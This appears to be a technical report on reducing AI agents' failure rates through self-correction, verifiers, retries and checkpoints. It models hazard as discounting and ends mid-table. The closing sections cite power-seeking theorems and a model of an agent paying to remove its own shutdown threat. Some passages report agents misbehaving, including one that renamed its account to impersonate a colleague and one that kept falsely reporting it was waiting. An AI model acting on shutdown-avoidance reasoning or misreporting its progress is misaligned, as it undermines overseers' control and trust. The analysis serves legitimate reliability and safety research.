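# How error recovery, retries and checkpoints lower the failure hazard of AI agents

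## Failure rates, survival and discounting in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil what comes after. Developers can lower the failure rate by training models to make fewer mistakes or by building systems that recover from them. Recovery may also change which actions are worth taking early in a task, because building a tool or gathering data helps only if the run lasts long enough to use them.

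*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. This software is also called a scaffold. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, splits an agent into a log of everything that has happened in the session, a loop that calls the model and passes on its requests, and a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code and edit files. A failure can start in any of these parts, and engineers can repair the loop or the log without changing the model.

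### One mistake, two outcomes

Suppose a company asks an agent to add yearly subscriptions to a billing program that handles only monthly ones. Early on, the agent writes a function that returns the yearly price in cents, while the rest of the program expects dollars. The code runs without errors. Over the next sixty steps, the agent builds an invoice page, a reminder email and a sales report on top of that function, then reports that the work is finished. The first yearly customer gets a bill for $12,000 instead of $120.

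If we add a test that computes a known customer's invoice after every change and compares it with the right amount, the test fails as soon as the model has written the function. The output shows 12,000 instead of 120, the model corrects one line, and the run continues. The same mistake that ruined the task in the run without the test now adds only a couple of steps.

An Anthropic engineering post from March 2026 describes a case of this kind. A single agent built a program for making video games, but the game characters appeared on screen without responding to input. The link between their definitions and the running game was broken, with no visible sign of where. A second run used the same model but added a planning agent and an evaluating agent, which clicked through the running program and sent back bug reports. This run produced a playable game, but it cost more than twenty times as much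 and started from a far more detailed plan, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's contribution.

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Wang and colleagues define a *fault* as a candidate cause, an *error* as a deviation in the system's state, and a *failure* as a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the billing example, the confusion about units is the fault, the wrong price inside the program is the error, and the wrong bill is the failure. Recovery takes place after an error occurs and before it leads to a failure.

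An error is *fatal* if the task can no longer succeed after it, and *recoverable* otherwise. Whether an error is fatal often depends on the scaffold. In an early version of its agent service, Anthropic kept the log, the loop and the sandbox together in one container, a packaged computing environment, and a crash of that container destroyed the session. The engineers then moved the log and the loop outside the container. Even if containers crash as often as before, a crash no longer destroys the session, because the model receives it as an ordinary tool error and can ask for a new container and try again.

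A *silent* error produces no visible sign when the agent makes it, as with the price in cents. Silent errors are hard to recover from because nothing triggers recovery. Even when signs do appear, the agent may not act on them. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, even though two observations in the log showed the problem.

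### Four ways to recover

Self-correction means the model detects and repairs its own error within a run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, adds that the repair must come before the error compounds. A verifier is a test, a program or a second model that accepts or rejects a piece of work, like the invoice test above. A retry is a new attempt at a step, a segment or a whole task after a failure. Retrying is safe only if the failed attempt had no effect or the receiving system can detect duplicates, since a repeated payment order may pay twice.

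A checkpoint is a saved state of an agent's run, and rollback returns the run to that state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the model's context and its working environment at matching moments, so the agent can go back to an earlier point and resume with what it learned from the abandoned attempt. Rollback does not undo external effects, which are changes outside the saved state. In the Alex Turner case, for example, restoring the agent would leave the account renamed.

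### Hazard and survival

The *hazard* at step t, written λ_t, is the chance that a run fails at that step, given that it has not failed before. *Survival* is the chance that the run has not failed by a given point. The chance of surviving N steps is the product (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_N), because the run has to get past every step.

In the simplest case, every step must succeed, each succeeds with the same probability p, and the steps are independent. The probability of surviving N steps is then p^N. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time, and its chance of survival falls below one half at step 69. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives e^(−εN) as an upper bound on the chance of success, (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the chance of error per step and εN is the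 expected number of errors. At a 2% error rate over 100 steps, the expected number is two, so a run without a fatal error is unlikely.

The formula p^N is a baseline, not a forecast. It ignores recovery by counting any error as the end of the run, and it assumes that errors are independent, when in fact they cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of the gap may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong.

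Because errors cluster, error-free runs can be more common than the average error rate suggests. If the two software engineering rates held exactly and nothing else affected errors, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. With independent errors at that rate, fewer than 1% of 100-step runs would be error-free, but with clustering about 5% would be. Clustering also makes an agent that has made one mistake much more likely to make another than the average rate suggests, so recovery has to work at that point.

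*Base reliability* is the share of steps on which the model makes no error, before anything around it catches errors. The *effective hazard* is the rate of failures that end the task, excluding errors that the agent or its scaffold catches and repairs. Suppose a model errs on 2% of steps and every unrepaired error is fatal. If tests lead to the repair of 90% of errors, the effective hazard falls to 0.2% and survival over 100 steps rises from 13% to 82%, while base reliability stays at 98%. This calculation overstates the benefit of the tests because it assumes that each repair is complete and uses no extra resources.

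A constant hazard is an assumption. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it roughly fits results on one set of tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot by themselves show whether the hazard stays constant within a task. A constant hazard is still the natural place to start, partly because it affects the value of later rewards so simply.

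### Why a constant hazard acts as a discount

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, designers usually give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.98, a reward 100 steps away counts for 13% of its full value. This equals the survival probability from the previous section because an agent with a 98% chance of surviving each step has a 13% chance of surviving all 100 steps to collect the reward.

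*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on work by the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou to connect discounting with survival. If s(t) is the probability of surviving to time t, an agent that collects a reward r at time t only if it survives, and cares only about the average outcome, should value that reward at s(t) × r. In continuous time, the hazard is the rate at which the logarithm of survival falls, h(t) = −d/dt ln s(t). If the hazard is a constant λ and survival is certain at time zero, then s(t) = e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). A hazard of zero gives γ = 1, so later rewards keep their full value, and γ falls towards zero as the hazard grows.

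The equivalence holds for policies, or rules for choosing actions, as well as for single rewards. A constant hazard multiplies the probability of every move from one state to the next by e^(−λ). After t moves, the product of these factors is e^(−λt), which plays the same role as γ^t in an ordinary discounted sum. Any policy therefore has the same value for an agent that discounts by γ and never fails as for an agent that does not discount but stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. This result requires that failure wipes out all later reward and that the hazard is the same whatever the agent does.

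The *implicit discount* is the reduction in the value of later payoffs due to the chance of failing before they arrive. It comes from risk rather than a preference for the present. Similarly, a lender who charges a shaky borrower more interest to cover the chance of default may still be patient. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, an article on Sozou's hypothesis, makes the same distinction for human choices: if people value a delayed reward at its expected value, dislike of waiting plays no part in the discount.

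When an agent is both impatient and at risk of failure, its discount factor is multiplied by its chance of surviving each step. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that discounts by γ and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step, so its effective discount factor is γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and no risk, a reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total. A shutdown risk of 1% per step cuts that to about 50. Better recovery can reduce the part of the discount that comes from failure, but not the part that comes from impatience.

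All of this assumes that the agent knows the hazard. If it doesn't, it has to average survival over the possible rates, and the average no longer falls exponentially. Fedus and colleagues show, again following Sozou, that if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, survival to time t is 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists call this shape hyperbolic discounting. At long delays it declines much more slowly than an exponential, because the runs that have lasted a long time are mostly those that had a low hazard to begin with. The table compares the cases, with the uncertain hazard averaging 2%.

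| Steps until the payoff | Constant hazard of 2% | Constant hazard of 0.2% | Uncertain hazard, mean 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 33% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 55% | 14% |

For a payoff ten steps away the choice of column hardly matters. At 300 steps it decides whether the payoff is worth considering.

Fedus and colleagues tested the uncertain case in a small simulated world where an agent picks one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, and each episode has its own hidden hazard. Hyperbolic discounting estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. However, an agent with a well-chosen single factor of 0.975 still picked the right path, which shows that an agent can choose well with inaccurate value estimates, at least when it has few options.

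### Early actions and the two questions

The implicit discount is relevant to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, a long-running argument about advanced AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis holds that some subgoals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Pursuing these subgoals typically takes effort or resources early on and helps the agent only later, so the argument assumes that the agent will still be able to benefit by then.

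Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many idealised environments the best policies for most reward functions avoid shutdown. The theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. It is only a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the factor is close to but below 1. Their narrower result, that optimal policies tend to keep options open, holds at every discount factor but requires symmetries that few environments have. The usefulness of survival also depends on the length of the task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to an agent sent to fetch coffee only until the coffee arrives.

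A lower hazard raises the value of investing in a tool that the agent will use a hundred steps later, but it can weaken the case for self-protection. In Saklakov's model, the agent can remove the threat of shutdown at a one-off cost, and a lower hazard makes this less worthwhile because there is less danger to remove. The break-even conditions for an early action depend on its cost and on when its benefits arrive.

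An agent also won't necessarily take an action just because it is worthwhile. Thorstad's critique of the convergence thesis, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents would pursue them. Thorstad disputes the prediction that agents will catastrophically seize power, but the distinction applies equally to an agent that could save fifty steps by writing a script first. The equivalence between hazard and discounting describes the value of an action, but a language model need not calculate that value, and it may act the same way whether its runs usually survive or usually fail.

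That leaves two separate questions. How far do self-correction, verifiers, retries and checkpoints lower the failure rate of agents' runs? And when that rate falls, do agents devote more resources to early actions?

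## Mathematical models of how recovery lowers the failure rate

We can answer part of the first question with arithmetic. If the model's own error rate stays fixed, and we know how often the agent notices its errors and how much extra work it takes to go back, we can calculate how far self-correction, verifiers, retries and checkpoints lower the effective hazard. The formulas below come from published papers. The worked numbers are this report's own calculations from those formulas, except where a source is credited.

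### Self-correction as a race against failure

The earlier estimate, in which tests led to the repair of 90% of errors, assumed that every repair was immediate. Usually an error stays in the agent's work for some time before the agent notices it or it does lasting damage. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run is *clean* if it contains no error, *contaminated* if it contains an error that the agent can still repair, and *failed* once an error has become fatal. The table gives the probability of moving from the state on the left to the state at the top in one step.

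| | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the model's own error rate, r is the chance of recovery and b is the chance that contamination turns into failure. For illustration, Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 and vary r.

After an error, repair comes before failure with probability r/(r + b). A run can fail only while it is contaminated, so the hazard at any step is b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. All runs start clean, so the hazard is zero at the first step and rises until that share settles. The hazard levels off at h, the smaller solution of h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0, and from then on the number of surviving runs is multiplied by 1 − h at each step.

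| Recovery chance r | Errors repaired before they turn fatal | Long-run hazard | Average steps until failure | Survival over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 53 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.88% | 120 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.46% | 220 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.26% | 387 | 77% |

The model makes an error on 3% of its clean steps in every row, but the long-run hazard in the last row is less than a tenth of that in the first. Wang and colleagues report survival of about 0.1 for the first row and about 0.6 for the third, and conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on r.

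Lowering the chance b also reduces the hazard, but mostly when the agent can recover from errors. Suppose the agent works in a test copy of a database, so its errors take twice as long on average to become fatal and b falls to 0.025. Without recovery, the long-run hazard only drops from 3% to 2.5%, because every error still ends the run eventually. With r at 0.5, the hazard drops from 0.26% to 0.14%, because the agent has more time to repair each error.

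To recover, the agent has to notice the error, which it does with probability d at each step, and then repair it, which works with probability f, so r = d × f. An agent that notices an error half the time and repairs a fifth of what it notices has an r of 0.1. Perfect detection would raise r only to 0.2, which leaves a hazard of 0.55%. Lowering the hazard further would require better repairs.

The product d × f also assumes that every error gets a fresh chance of repair at each step. Some errors may get none, for instance because the model has misinterpreted the task and doesn't detect them. Suppose a fifth of errors are undetectable and the agent recovers from the rest with r = 0.5. The average r is then 0.4. Runs would last 320 steps on average if every error had that chance of repair, but they last only 142 because the first undetectable error always ends the run.

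### Chains with more states

The three-state model is an *absorbing Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities until it enters a state it cannot leave. The probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits larger chains of this kind to logs of agent runs. The states are activities such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and every run ends in success or failure.

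The central formula, which goes back to the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, is N = (I − Q)^(−1), where Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving between the unfinished states. N gives the expected number of visits to each of these states before the run ends. The overall chance of success is the expected number of visits to each state times the chance of finishing successfully from there at the next step, summed over all the unfinished states.

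If a clean run in the three-state model has a 1% chance of finishing its task at each step, the chance of success is 25% with no recovery. It rises to 50% when the recovery probability r is 0.1, 67% when r is 0.25 and 79% when r is 0.5.

The same matrix shows where a small improvement would help most. To a first approximation, the gain from redirecting some runs from one state to another is the number of visits to the first state, times the share redirected, times the difference in the chance of success between the two states. In the example, raising r from 0 to 0.01 adds 3.6 percentage points to the success rate, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.3 points. The gain is smaller at 0.5 because runs spend less time contaminated, and a contaminated run is nearly as likely to succeed as a clean one.

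*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested its method on artificial logs generated by absorbing chains, and the fitted success curves came within 0.053 of the curves for runs held back from the fitting. The method can recover a chain when there is one, but this test doesn't show whether real agents behave like such chains. Another test used 15 artificial datasets in which the next step depended on the last two states instead of one. Comparing success times detected this dependence in none of the datasets, while comparing one-step and two-step models detected it in all of them. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still misdescribe how one error leads to the next, which a model of recovery has to get right.

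### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can catch an agent's error before the agent builds on it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often an accepted answer is still wrong when the agent repeats each step until an imperfect verifier accepts the result. Let ε be the model's error rate, p_a the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and p_r the chance that it rejects a right one. Each attempt produces an accepted wrong answer with probability ε × p_a and an accepted right answer with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r). The residual error rate is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

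If a model errs on 5% of steps, and a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, the verifier passes a wrong answer on 1% of attempts and a right one on 90.25%. About 1.1% of accepted answers are therefore wrong. If the agent accepts an answer only when two independent checks pass it, the pass rates for wrong and right answers are each squared, to 4% and 90.25%, and the error rate among accepted answers falls to 0.23%.

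| Checks on each step | Residual error rate | Attempts per step | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 | 0.6% |
| One | 1.10% | 1.10 | 33% |
| Two independent | 0.23% | 1.16 | 79% |
| Two with the same blind spot | 1.15% | 1.15 | 31% |

Each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by p_a/(1 − p_r), which here is about 0.21. Checking therefore helps only if the verifier accepts wrong answers less often than right ones, but the verifier does not have to be very accurate. Capping retries raises the error rate only slightly in this example. An agent that stops after two attempts, and keeps the second answer even if the verifier rejects it, has a residual error rate of 1.4%.

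The last row of the table assumes instead that the verifier always accepts a particular fifth of wrong answers, perhaps because it misreads the instructions in the same way as the model, and always rejects the others. A single check does as well as before, because the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall. But a second check catches no more wrong answers and rejects another 5% of the right ones, so the share of wrong answers among those accepted goes up slightly.

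Zhao and colleagues cover this case by letting the chance of acceptance vary from answer to answer, as it did in their tests on GPT-6 Astra. If V is the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer, the share of wrong answers that pass t checks is the average of V^t, which can be much larger than (the average of V)^t. If a tenth of wrong answers always pass, repeating the check will never catch them. Such blind spots are a concern because, as Wang and colleagues point out, verifiers often rely on the same information as the agent they check.

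Long tasks can require many more attempts when the verifier rejects right answers. Suppose an agent has to complete 1,000 steps with at most a 5% chance of any error. If checks are independent, the agent needs five checks per answer and about 1.4 attempts per step with the verifier above. If the verifier instead rejects 30% of right answers, the agent needs six checks per answer and about nine attempts per step, because few right answers pass all six. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of model calls in this setting grows faster than the length of the task whenever the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones.

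An agent without a verifier could sample each step several times and keep the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues show that this can be far less efficient than using a verifier. In the hardest tasks they construct, later steps give no sign of an earlier mistake, and the number of samples per step has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. Keeping the risk of any error below 5% over 100 steps then takes more than 250 samples per step. With a perfect verifier, the agent needs 1.7 attempts per step on average, however long the task is.

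### Retries from the start and from checkpoints

So far the agent has repaired errors without losing other work. A cruder method is to restart the task from the beginning after each failure. Suppose a run has a hazard of 2% per step and the scaffold detects every failure immediately. If the task takes 100 successful steps in a row, the agent completes it on 13% of attempts, so it makes about 7.5 attempts on average. The failed attempts last 35 steps on average. The expected total is (0.98^(−100) − 1)/0.02, or about 327 steps.

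If the scaffold saves a checkpoint after every tenth step without overhead, a failure loses at most ten steps of work. Each ten-step segment then takes (0.98^(−10) − 1)/0.02, or about 11.2 steps on average, so the whole task takes about 112. The difference between the totals with and without checkpoints grows quickly with the length of the task.

| Length of task | Expected steps, restarting from the beginning | Expected steps, checkpoint every 10 |
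|---|---|---|
| 100 | 327 | 112 |
| 200 | 2,793 | 224 |
| 300 | 21,387 | 336 |

Checkpoints reduce the expected work from growing exponentially with the length of the task to growing in proportion to it, with exponential growth only in the distance between checkpoints.

The mathematics of checkpoints comes from supercomputing, where programs run for days on thousands of processors and some part of the machine fails every few hours. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, give the expected time to complete a piece of work of length w and save it:

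e^(λR) × (D + 1/λ + m) × (e^(λ(w + C)) − 1)

Here λ is the error rate, C is the time to save a checkpoint, R is the time to restore one, D is the downtime after an error, and m is the average delay before the system detects it. The length w appears only in the last factor, which grows exponentially, and m only multiplies the total. Slow detection therefore increases the time lost to each error but does not change the best distance between checkpoints, as long as the system keeps every checkpoint.

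### How often to save and check

Real checkpoints take time, so saving more often reduces repeated work but adds overhead. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues give a simple derivation of the standard formula for the best interval in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*. Let W be the amount of work between checkpoints, C the time needed to save a checkpoint, and μ the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction C/W of the time. A failure strikes halfway through a segment on average, so repeated work takes up a fraction of about W/(2μ). The sum is smallest when the two fractions are equal, at W = √(2μC). This is the *Young-Daly formula*, first published by J. W. Young in 1974 and later refined by J. T. Daly. If failures occur every 50 steps and a checkpoint takes as long as one step, the formula gives an interval of ten steps.

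The formula assumes that a failure stops the program immediately, like a crash. An agent's error is often silent until something checks the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore analyse an agent that runs k steps, calls a perfect verifier, and returns to the last accepted checkpoint if the verifier finds an error. If the task has n steps and one check costs c model calls, the expected cost is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

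The three factors are the number of segments, the work in one attempt at a segment, and the average number of attempts per segment. With β = −ln(1 − ε), the segment length that minimizes total work is k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c). When the error rate is small and a check takes little work, this is close to √(c/ε). It lacks the factor of 2 under the root in the Young-Daly formula because a silent error wastes the whole segment rather than half of it.

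With a 2% error rate per step and a check that takes one model call, the best interval between checks is 6.6 steps. Checking every seven steps takes about 1.32 calls per completed step and checking every ten takes 1.35, so an approximate interval is good enough. Checking after every step takes 2.04 calls, and checking a 100-step task only at the end takes 7.6. At the best interval, the overhead is roughly 2√(cε) calls per step, where c is the number of calls per check and ε is the error rate, so a model with a quarter of the error rate has about half the overhead.

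These intervals depend on each check taking a fixed amount of compute. Running a test suite may take about the same compute after one step as after ten, but a second model that reads every step uses more compute on longer segments. Zhao and colleagues show that if the compute is strictly proportional to the length of the segment, the best policy is to check after every step, because waiting saves no compute.

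Step-by-step checks and checkpoints also work well together. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a task has 1,020 steps, the model errs on 5% of them, and a lightweight local verifier passes 1% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Checkpoints alone, with a perfect check about every five steps, take 1.81 calls per step. Local checks alone take 1.63 calls per step and leave up to a 5% chance of an error somewhere in the task. Combining a local check on every step with a perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 calls per step and leaves no errors. The local check catches most mistakes early, so the agent rarely has to repeat a long segment.

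### Checkpoints that contain the error

Rollback helps only if the saved state is correct. In the billing example, a scaffold that saved the program every ten steps would have stored the wrong price six times before anyone received a bill. If it kept only the last three versions, all three would have contained the wrong price.

Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk that a supercomputer detects an error too late, when all its saved checkpoints were made after the error occurred. Their example machine has an error about every nine hours, takes about 18 minutes on average to detect it, and keeps three checkpoints. When saving a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the most efficient interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the risk over ten days of work is about 1 in 2,600. When saving takes only one minute, the most efficient interval falls below 35 minutes and the risk rises to 1 in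 2, because the three checkpoints cover a much shorter period.

Saving less often reduces the risk. In the second case, an interval of about 110 minutes lowers it to 1 in 10,000 but raises the share of time lost to saving and repeating work from just under 10% to 15%. The alternative is to verify the state immediately before saving it. Aupy and colleagues show that with a reliable check at that point, the system always has a correct checkpoint to return to and needs to store very few. Agents that save automatically after every step don't have this guarantee.

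### Detection, restorable state, independence and budget

The figures of 327 and 112 steps hold only if the scaffold detects every failure and can undo it. Some share u of errors may be fatal despite the checkpoints, because nothing detects them or because they have external effects. With a 2% error rate and a checkpoint every ten steps, the chance of completing 100 steps is 80% if u is a tenth and 35% if it is a half. More frequent checkpoints barely help, since they reduce repeated work but not the share of errors that are fatal. That share may be large in practice. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

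Retries also help only if a new attempt has a reasonable chance of going differently. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts. If attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, three attempts still give 50%. In an intermediate case, where the agent has an 80% success rate on half of the tasks and 20% on the rest, the figure is 74%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves in general that, for a given average success rate, variation in the conditions that attempts share can only lower the chance that at least one succeeds.

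The checkpoint formula can still bound the expected cost when errors are not independent. Zhao and colleagues show that if the hazard, meaning the chance of an error after a series of correct steps, always lies between a lower and an upper bound, including after every rollback, then the expected cost lies between the values of T(k) at those two bounds. An average error rate alone is not enough to establish this range.

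Whether rollback lowers the error rate depends on what causes the clustering of errors described earlier. If the cause is mistakes left in the model's context, removing them should bring the error rate back down. If the cause is a hard stretch of the task, the agent returns to the same difficulty and may fail there repeatedly. Engineers who know that the hazard changes over a run can also adjust the spacing between checkpoints. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that the spacing should grow when failures become rarer as a program runs, although nobody knows the optimal schedule unless the hazard is constant.

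Every retry uses time and money. With unlimited attempts, perfect detection and full rollback, the agent eventually finishes and the effective hazard is zero, with or without checkpoints. If time or money is limited, the agent can run out before it finishes, so the hazard is no longer zero. If the agent in the earlier example can take at most 150 steps, it completes the 100-step task 27% of the time by restarting from the beginning and more than 99% of the time with a checkpoint every ten steps. The model makes errors at the same rate in both cases, but only the agent with checkpoints usually has enough steps left to repeat the work it loses.

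## When a lower failure rate makes an early costly action worthwhile

A scaffold that keeps runs going after errors gives an agent more time to benefit from its early actions. This strengthens the case for an early costly action, but how much depends on when the payoff arrives, whether the action takes money or extra steps, and what happens to the agent's work after a failure. The break-even figures below are this report's own calculations unless a source is credited. Most compare a hazard of 2% per step with one of 0.2%, as in the earlier example where tests led to the repair of 90% of errors. The figures are for an agent that values a payoff at its expected size.

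### Benefits that arrive at every step

Suppose an agent runs an online shop and can pay $1,000 for software that raises profit by a fixed amount at each of the next 200 steps. If the run fails, the shop keeps what it has earned but earns nothing more. With a benefit b per step and a hazard λ, the expected benefit over n steps is

b × ((1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … + (1 − λ)^n) = b × (1 − λ)(1 − (1 − λ)^n)/λ

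The purchase breaks even when this equals the cost c. At a hazard of 2%, the 200 uncertain steps are worth about 48 certain ones, so the software has to bring in $20.80 per step, or 2.1% of its cost, to break even. At 0.2%, they are worth about 165 certain steps, and the software needs to bring in only $6.10 per step. With no hazard, it needs to bring in $5. Software that brings in $10 per step would lose about $520 on average at the higher hazard and gain about $650 at the lower one.

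The table gives the break-even benefit per step as a share of the cost.

| Steps over which the benefit arrives | Hazard of 2% | Hazard of 0.2% | No hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.1% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 0.61% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.23% | 0.1% |

Over 20 steps, a tenfold cut in the hazard barely changes the break-even return, because most runs last that long anyway. Over 1,000 steps, it lowers the break-even return almost ninefold. At a hazard of 2%, the last 800 steps add almost nothing to the expected benefit, because fewer than 2% of runs get past step 200. If the benefit never ended, the break-even return would be λ/(1 − λ), which is close to the hazard λ when λ is small.

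The hazard matters more when the benefit is delayed. If the software takes 50 steps to set up and then works for 200, the break-even return is 5.7% at a hazard of 2% and 0.67% at a hazard of 0.2%. At the higher hazard, most runs fail during setup.

Recovery can produce this effect without any change in the agent's underlying model. An example uses the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, with errors on 3% of clean steps and a benefit assumed to continue until the run fails. The break-even return over 200 steps is 1.9% if the agent never recovers from errors, and 0.64% if it has a 50% chance of recovering at each contaminated step.

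An agent whose hazard is uncertain should be more willing to invest than one whose hazard is known to be 2%. With the uncertain hazard from the first section, which averages 2%, the break-even return over 200 steps is 1.2%.

### A single payoff at the end

Many tasks pay only on completion. Suppose a client will pay an agent for a market forecast that takes 100 steps, and the agent could spend ten more steps at the start collecting better data. The run has to survive the original 100 steps in either case, so their hazard cancels out of the comparison. The extra work is worthwhile if

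payoff with the action / payoff without it > (1 − λ)^(−10)

The better data must raise the reward by 22% at a hazard of 2% and by 2% at a hazard of 0.2%. These thresholds would be the same for a task of 5,000 steps. A long wait for the reward is not in itself a reason against the early action, because the agent has to wait whether or not it takes that action.

The result changes if the agent spends money instead of taking extra steps. A dataset costs $100 whether or not the agent finishes the task, but it raises the client's payment only if the agent does. For the 100-step task, the dataset has to add $754 to the payment to break even at a hazard of 2%, $122 at 0.2% and $100 with no hazard. Money spent at the start is at risk for the whole task, while extra steps add risk only while the agent is carrying them out.

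Some early actions help more when the hazard is high, because they shorten the task and give the agent fewer chances to fail. For example, a script that takes ten steps to write and saves fifty later ones cuts a 100-step task to 60 steps. That raises the chance of success from 13% to 30% at a hazard of 2% per step, and from 82% to 89% at 0.2%. With no hazard, the agent would succeed anyway and the script would only save time. In this example, a lower hazard weakens the case for writing the script.

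### Restarts, checkpoints and early work

So far one number has described the survival of both the task and the agent's work, but with recovery methods the two can differ. Restarting from scratch after a failure lets the task continue but loses the agent's earlier work, while a checkpoint taken after the early action preserves that work.

By the restart formula from the previous section, the same 100-step task takes an expected 327 steps with a 2% hazard, immediate detection of every failure and no limit on attempts. Adding a ten-step early action raises that total to 411, an increase of 84. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the total rises from 112 to 123, an increase of about 11. If the agent's only checkpoint comes just after the early action, the increase is also about 11 steps, because later failures no longer force the agent to repeat the action.

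Repeated failures can also make saved work more valuable, especially when that work survives each failure but the agent's other progress is lost. Suppose the agent spends the ten steps building a tool that shortens the rest of the task. If each restart destroys the tool, it has to save more than ten steps to be worth building. If the tool survives but the agent has to restart the rest of the task after each failure, saving two steps is enough, because the agent uses the tool in every attempt. With checkpoints every ten steps, the agent repeats little work, so the tool again has to save more than ten steps.

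The same distinction matters for the online shop. Suppose an error on 2% of steps triggers a restart that keeps the shop open but wipes the new software. The task's effective hazard is zero, but the software has only a 98% chance of surviving each step, so its break-even return is still 2.1%. If a checkpoint preserves the software and recovery takes no time, the break-even return falls to 0.5%. An evaluation that records only whether the task survived would not show this difference.

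Rolling back an agent does not reverse its payments. If it bought a software licence after the checkpoint, the licence remains valid, but the restored agent may have no record of it and may buy another. A checkpoint protects the value of an early action only if it includes the result and whatever record the agent needs to find and use it.

### Time and money spent on recovery

When an agent has a limited number of steps, an early action leaves fewer for recovery. In the earlier example, an agent limited to 150 steps completed the 100-step task 27% of the time by restarting from the beginning when it failed. Adding a ten-step action lowers this to 20%, so the action has to raise the payoff by 36% to be worthwhile. The threshold was 22% for an agent with one attempt and no step limit, because the action made that attempt longer but didn't use up steps needed for another.

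With a checkpoint every ten steps and the same budget, the ten-step action lowers the chance of completion from more than 99% to about 98%, so a 2% increase in the payoff is enough to justify it. Checkpoints help because they leave steps in the budget that the agent can use for early work.

Checks also reduce the number of steps on which an investment can earn a return. Suppose the shop's agent makes errors on 2% of steps, and a perfect verifier checks its work every seven steps and triggers a rollback if it finds an error. The agent then needs about 1.32 model calls per completed step, according to the formula of Zhao and colleagues. It therefore completes about 152 steps in 200 calls, and the break-even return on the software is 0.66%. This is well below the 2.1% for an agent without recovery, but above the 0.5% implied by a hazard of zero.

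### Accumulation and self-protection

A lower failure hazard makes investing in tools more worthwhile but can make self-protection less worthwhile, as in Saklakov's model. The table compares the most an agent should give up for each kind of action over 200 steps.

| Early action | Hazard of 2% | Hazard of 0.2% | No hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire a tool that earns 1 unit per step | 48 | 165 | 200 |
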